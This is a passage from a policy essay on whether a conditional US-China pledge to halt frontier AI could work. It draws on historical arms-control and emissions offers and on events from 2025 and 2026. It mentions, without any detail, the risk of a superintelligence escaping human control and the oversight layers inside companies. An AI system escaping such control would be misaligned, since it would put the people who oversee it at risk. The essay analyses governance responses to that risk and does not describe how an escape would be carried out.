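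Most nuclear states have stopped testing even though the test ban treaty is not in force. IPPNW, the medical campaign against nuclear weapons, says in *30 years later* (2026) that all signatories are complying with the treaty. This is "we will if you will" restraint, backed by a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and it may not last. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny.

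### The European Union's offer on emissions

In 2007, the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever anyone else did. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable emission reductions" and developing countries contributed "adequately". Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010) quotes this wording from a letter to the United Nations.

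Nobody had settled what "comparable" meant. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Exploring comparable post-2012 reduction efforts for Annex I countries* (2008) covers six ways of measuring it. Equal percentage cuts, equal costs and equal emissions per person, for example, would require very different reductions from the same country, so a government that wanted to trigger the higher target could not have known exactly how much it had to do. Other countries were also waiting. According to testimony to Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca, Japan and Australia had set conditions on their own targets.

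The required global agreement was not reached at the 2009 Copenhagen summit or in time to affect the target, the Climate Policy Info Hub explains, and the EU stayed at 20%. In 2011 the EU's lead negotiator said the offer was still open but that relaxing its conditions was "politically not on the cards", according to Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*.

The offer might have failed even with a clearer condition. If other countries met it, the EU would cut its emissions by a further 10% of their 1990 level, which was a weak reason for the United States or China to remake its energy policy. The campaign group CAN Europe argued in *Europe's -20% emissions target is far too weak* (2009) that the 20% target needed almost no effort and that deeper cuts would save Europe money, so there was no sense in waiting for others. If CAN Europe was right, the condition delayed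 cuts that were worth making anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's request is less open to that criticism, because they think a country gains nothing by halting alone.

### Comparing the cases

| Offer | What it promised | Condition | Could others see compliance? | Were talks under way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval plan, 1921 | Scrapping of named ships | Britain and Japan accept | Yes | Yes | Treaty in three months, ended in 1936 |
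| US test pause, 1958 | One year without tests | No Soviet tests | Yes, except for small underground tests | Talks proposed with the offer | Pause of almost three years |
| US atmospheric pledge, 1963 | No atmospheric tests | No such tests by others | Yes | Talks already arranged | Treaty in two months |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | No tests at all | 44 listed states ratify | Mostly | Talks complete | Not in force |
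| EU emissions offer, 2007 | 30% cut instead of 20% | "Comparable" cuts by others | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Higher target never triggered |

Specific promises did better than vague ones, but the comprehensive test ban is specific and has still not taken effect. The three American offers also required only one or two other governments to respond. Each was made during talks or alongside a proposal for them, so a foreign government that liked the offer could pursue it in those talks. A conditional declaration on AI with no negotiation attached would lack that advantage.

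These comparisons are weak evidence at best. Four famous cases are not a fair sample, because historians write less about offers that came to nothing, and including a few of those weakens the pattern. In July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The offer was specific, involved one other government and came at a summit, but the Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests that Kennedy and Macmillan proposed in 1961 was a broadly similar offer, and the Soviet Union rejected that too. Nor can anyone know whether the poor and tired governments of 1921 would have reached a similar deal without Hughes's speech.

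People also tend to find what they are looking for in these histories. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), writes that commentators in the 1920s cited Hughes as proof that boldness works. By the 1940s, after Japan had gone to war, many cited the conference as an example of wishful thinking.

### How AI differs

Governments owned the battleships and the bombs, so a president could stop work on them by order. But private companies develop most frontier AI, so a leader who offers a halt would have to make them obey, probably through new laws. The Senate's vote in 1999 showed that a legislature may reject what a president has signed. Foreign governments would therefore have reason to discount a declaration from a leader who may not be able to carry it out.

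The financial incentives for an AI halt are also the opposite of those in 1921. Battleships earned nothing, and the three treasuries were relieved to stop paying for them. An AI halt would cost companies and their investors a great deal of expected income, and governments would lose tax revenue and growth. The closest historical case is the EU's offer, which also affected private industry across the whole economy, and it is the one that drew no matching response. Hughes's plan set no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial types. AI has this problem throughout, since a data centre that trains a dangerous system can look much like one that serves ordinary customers.

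Governments also disagreed less about the earlier dangers. Admirals knew what a battleship could do, and scientists could measure radioactive fallout from tests. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that a superintelligence would escape human control. Two leaders could therefore make identical declarations while disagreeing widely about the risk, and the less worried one would be more tempted to cheat, as in the worked example.

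A broken promise may also do more harm under an AI halt than it did under the nuclear testing moratorium. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed within two weeks, and neither side gained a decisive advantage. Eisenhower could overlook a few Soviet tests in 1958 because they would not give the Soviets such an advantage either. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single successful secret AI project would be fatal, so governments could tolerate far fewer violations and would need much more verification before relying on each other's word.

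## What leaders and companies said in 2025 and 2026

As of 8 December 2026, neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping appears to have said that his country would stop advancing frontier AI if the other did. Both spoke about AI several times that autumn, and they met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, but news reports of those meetings mention no such promise. Another country's leader may have made one without attracting much attention, but it would matter less because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose begins with the United States and China. The closest public statement came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who cannot make commitments on behalf of a country.

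### Sympathy in Washington

Soares writes that he has been talking to elected officials since mid-2023, increasingly often, and that many frank conversations in Washington have gone "encouragingly well". The officials he meets are probably more likely than most to take the subject seriously already, since those who don't have less reason to meet him. The Chinese government also learns nothing when an official agrees with him in private.

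Some support for the book was public. Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security aide in the White House, called it "a compelling case" and said that governments must take "collective and effective action". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. He still thought the book's proposals for "global guardrails" deserved "serious consideration". Shanahan's praise may be more useful to Yudkowsky and Soares than Wolfsthal's, because it shows that a military man can take international limits seriously without sharing their near-certainty of disaster. But neither man said that the United States should stop if China did. All seven people whose praise Soares lists are former officials or advisers, so they could not have made that promise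 on a government's behalf.

Serving politicians have also begun to talk about the danger. By one count from mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, about one in thirteen, had publicly discussed loss of control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks), up from a handful in early 2023. The number discussing it had been doubling every five or six months, so it may be much higher by now. But only about three of the 40 had become champions of the issue. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, and a senator who fears losing control of AI may conclude that America should build it first and build it carefully.

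### Doubts about a treaty

Some readers accept the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe but consider their remedy far too weak. If superintelligence would kill everyone, they argue, governments would need something like a world state, or a worldwide manhunt for anyone who knows how to build it, and even those would probably fail. They see a treaty as only a strongly worded resolution, because someone will keep developing AI as long as it makes money.

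This objection underrates MIRI's draft treaty, which requires chips to be registered, provides for inspections and permits military strikes on data centres. That makes it much stronger than a stern resolution, and it could work with a few powerful members if they were willing to enforce it on everyone else. The objection is stronger against a conditional declaration, which has no enforcement behind it.

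The same critics also think a treaty is politically out of reach. They may be right, but nobody can be sure until the relevant governments have had to answer a specific offer. Some defenders of the book add that campaigning for a treaty could make stronger measures easier to propose later. That is possible, though a failed campaign could also convince politicians that the subject is hopeless.

### The September 2026 exchange

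In September 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slowdown rather than a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit", or at least to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the American government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

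The American and Chinese governments both responded on 14 September. Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also called Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said that weekend would stop American progress. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI.

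Trump's posts fit a leader who sees a large prize and little danger. In the worked example, such a leader faces a prisoner's dilemma, so a declaration from Beijing would not change his choice. Trump may have been posturing, but he also called fears of extinction a "hoax" that month, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). An adviser who wanted him to make a conditional declaration would probably have to change his mind about the risk first.

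The Chinese response is harder to interpret, because Guo attacked the alarm but said little about limits. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms. Amodei had given Beijing good reason to be suspicious, because he wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and to go on denying China advanced chips. To a Chinese official, this could easily look like a request to stay behind. Forlini quotes a professor in Hong Kong who called the essay "self-serving editorializing", conveniently timed for when Chinese models were catching up.

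Yet the Chinese government shares some of Amodei's worries. That same month it published the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and recursive self-improvement, when an AI system could upgrade itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, saw "more common ground" between Amodei and Beijing than people might assume. The same article reports that China's latest five-year plan relies heavily on using AI across the economy. Both of MIRI's drafts would let people keep using existing models, which makes the plan less of an obstacle to a halt than it sounds.

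### What the governments agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month for a three-day summit. It ended with no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but they agreed to create a line of communication for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese government used almost the same words.

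Neither government mentioned stopping. But hotlines of this kind are among the measures that Scher and colleagues want governments to begin at once, and the dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss a conditional declaration, which they would otherwise lack. If either leader now offered to halt, the other side's officials could ask there what he meant.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

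- controls inside each company that monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of these is a halt, conditional or otherwise, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei, who signed it along with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord does show that fierce competitors will sign a document together if a president asks them to, so that none has to go first. A president who wanted to offer China a halt could ask the same companies to promise in advance to comply,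 which would remove some of the doubt about whether he could deliver it. But no Chinese company signed the accord, and Trump wanted the industry to police itself.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump's public refusal that day is awkward for Americans who say that China would never agree to limits.

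This doesn't show that Xi would accept a halt. "Coordination" can mean almost anything, and a leader who expects a refusal can call for cooperation without having to give anything up. Senator Lodge expected Hughes's naval offer to work this way in 1921. Trump could have tested Xi by asking what China would stop if the United States stopped too. A vague answer would have been informative, and a specific one might have started a negotiation.

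### Amodei's condition

Amodei's position seemed to shift within a week. On 30 November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. On 6 December he posted that the American industry should not pause alone, but that a global pause including China was worth attempting. He thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but wrote that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) adds that the pause would have to be verifiable.

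The two statements may be compatible. If China paused as well, the first of Amodei's three reasons would largely disappear. The other two would not, so he must think the time gained is worth some delay in the benefits. He estimated that a global pause would give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety. A halt with no fixed end date is a much bigger request, and Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Even if China agreed to stop, Amodei and MIRI would still disagree about the terms.

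They also disagree about where the danger comes from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of whoever builds the system, and that AI development doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep a careful company in the lead. Yudkowsky and Soares think care makes little difference with present methods, so they would rather nobody were in the lead.

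Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and a cynic could argue that promising to stop costs investors very little if the company expects its condition to fail. But Anthropic had already slowed down somewhat without waiting for anyone. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors.

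These steps make his concern more believable, but they are far smaller than a halt. They also suggest that he doesn't think every unilateral delay gives China an advantage. If so, the dispute is about how much of the lead to give up and for what purpose.

Lifland would go further. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This resembles Eisenhower's one-year test pause more than a conditional declaration. It would be harder to dismiss as empty talk, because the United States would be giving something up from the first day. If talks took 90 days, as they did after Hughes's offer, the pause would use up between a quarter and half of a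 lead of 6 to 12 months. A country that thought only its lead protected it from defeat would be afraid to give up that much of it to send a signal.

Amodei expects neither a pause nor a deal of this kind. According to AsiaOne, he considers it more realistic that democracies will slow down and constrain China through security measures and export controls, while the Chinese Communist Party holds back AI because it sees a threat to its rule. Because each side would be slowing down for its own reasons, a conditional declaration would add little unless one side began to doubt that the other was still slowing down.

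### Second place

In October the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten to hold back China's AI progress ("the threat of throttling") to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

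A threat like this could change the incentives of a government that sees little danger in superintelligence, but it has to come with a promise to lift it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants the restrictions to continue. If they will continue whatever China does, they give Beijing no reason to agree to a halt. An American president who said "we will stop if you stop, and then we will relax the chip controls" would give Beijing a reason. But relaxing the controls would remove one way to slow China down if it cheated, so the president might prefer to relax them in stages, as inspectors checked compliance.

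Salib and Goldstein's objection applies most directly to a speed limit, under which both countries keep moving towards superintelligence and the leader still reaches it first. Under a halt nobody reaches it, so being second matters less, though it would still matter somewhat. The most capable models are American, and MIRI's drafts would leave them in use while stopping Chinese companies from training better ones. China might accept that in exchange for something else, as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, though Japan later withdrew from that agreement.

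### An offer or a reason to continue

People often shorten positions like Amodei's to "only if China does". Someone who says "we will pause only if China does" has ruled out pausing alone but hasn't promised to pause if China agrees. A speaker who leaves out "only" has made that promise. As long as China refuses, both speakers go on building AI, so nobody can tell them apart by their actions.

Amodei's 6 December statement falls somewhere between the two. He said the attempt was worth making, which a person looking for an excuse would have less reason to say. But he was describing what the American industry and governments should do, and he did not say what Anthropic itself would do if China accepted. He could promise that Anthropic would stop if a list of named competitors, American and Chinese, stopped under inspection. On 30 November he did write that Anthropic would stop if it came to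 believe AI could not be built safely, but only Anthropic can judge whether that condition has been met.

Amodei's pessimism may also do some harm, because in an assurance game each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. A Chinese official who reads that a leading American executive considers the chance of a joint pause "very low" may conclude that the Americans aren't preparing for one. Amodei shouldn't pretend to be hopeful, but he could say what would raise his estimate, which would give Beijing something to respond to.

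A president who wanted Beijing to treat the sentence as an offer would have to add the missing terms. He might say that the United States will stop all training runs above 10^24 FLOP on the day that China does, that Chinese inspectors may come and check, and that his officials will bring a draft to the next round of the AI dialogue. China could still refuse, but it would have to refuse specific terms. The European Union's offer on emissions was too vague to force that choice on anyone.

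American officials now also have to be careful with the word "superintelligence". Mascellino reports that on the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A foreign diplomat could therefore read the template letter's ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI, which no major power would join and which Yudkowsky and Soares have not requested. An official could avoid this confusion by naming a limit on computing power.
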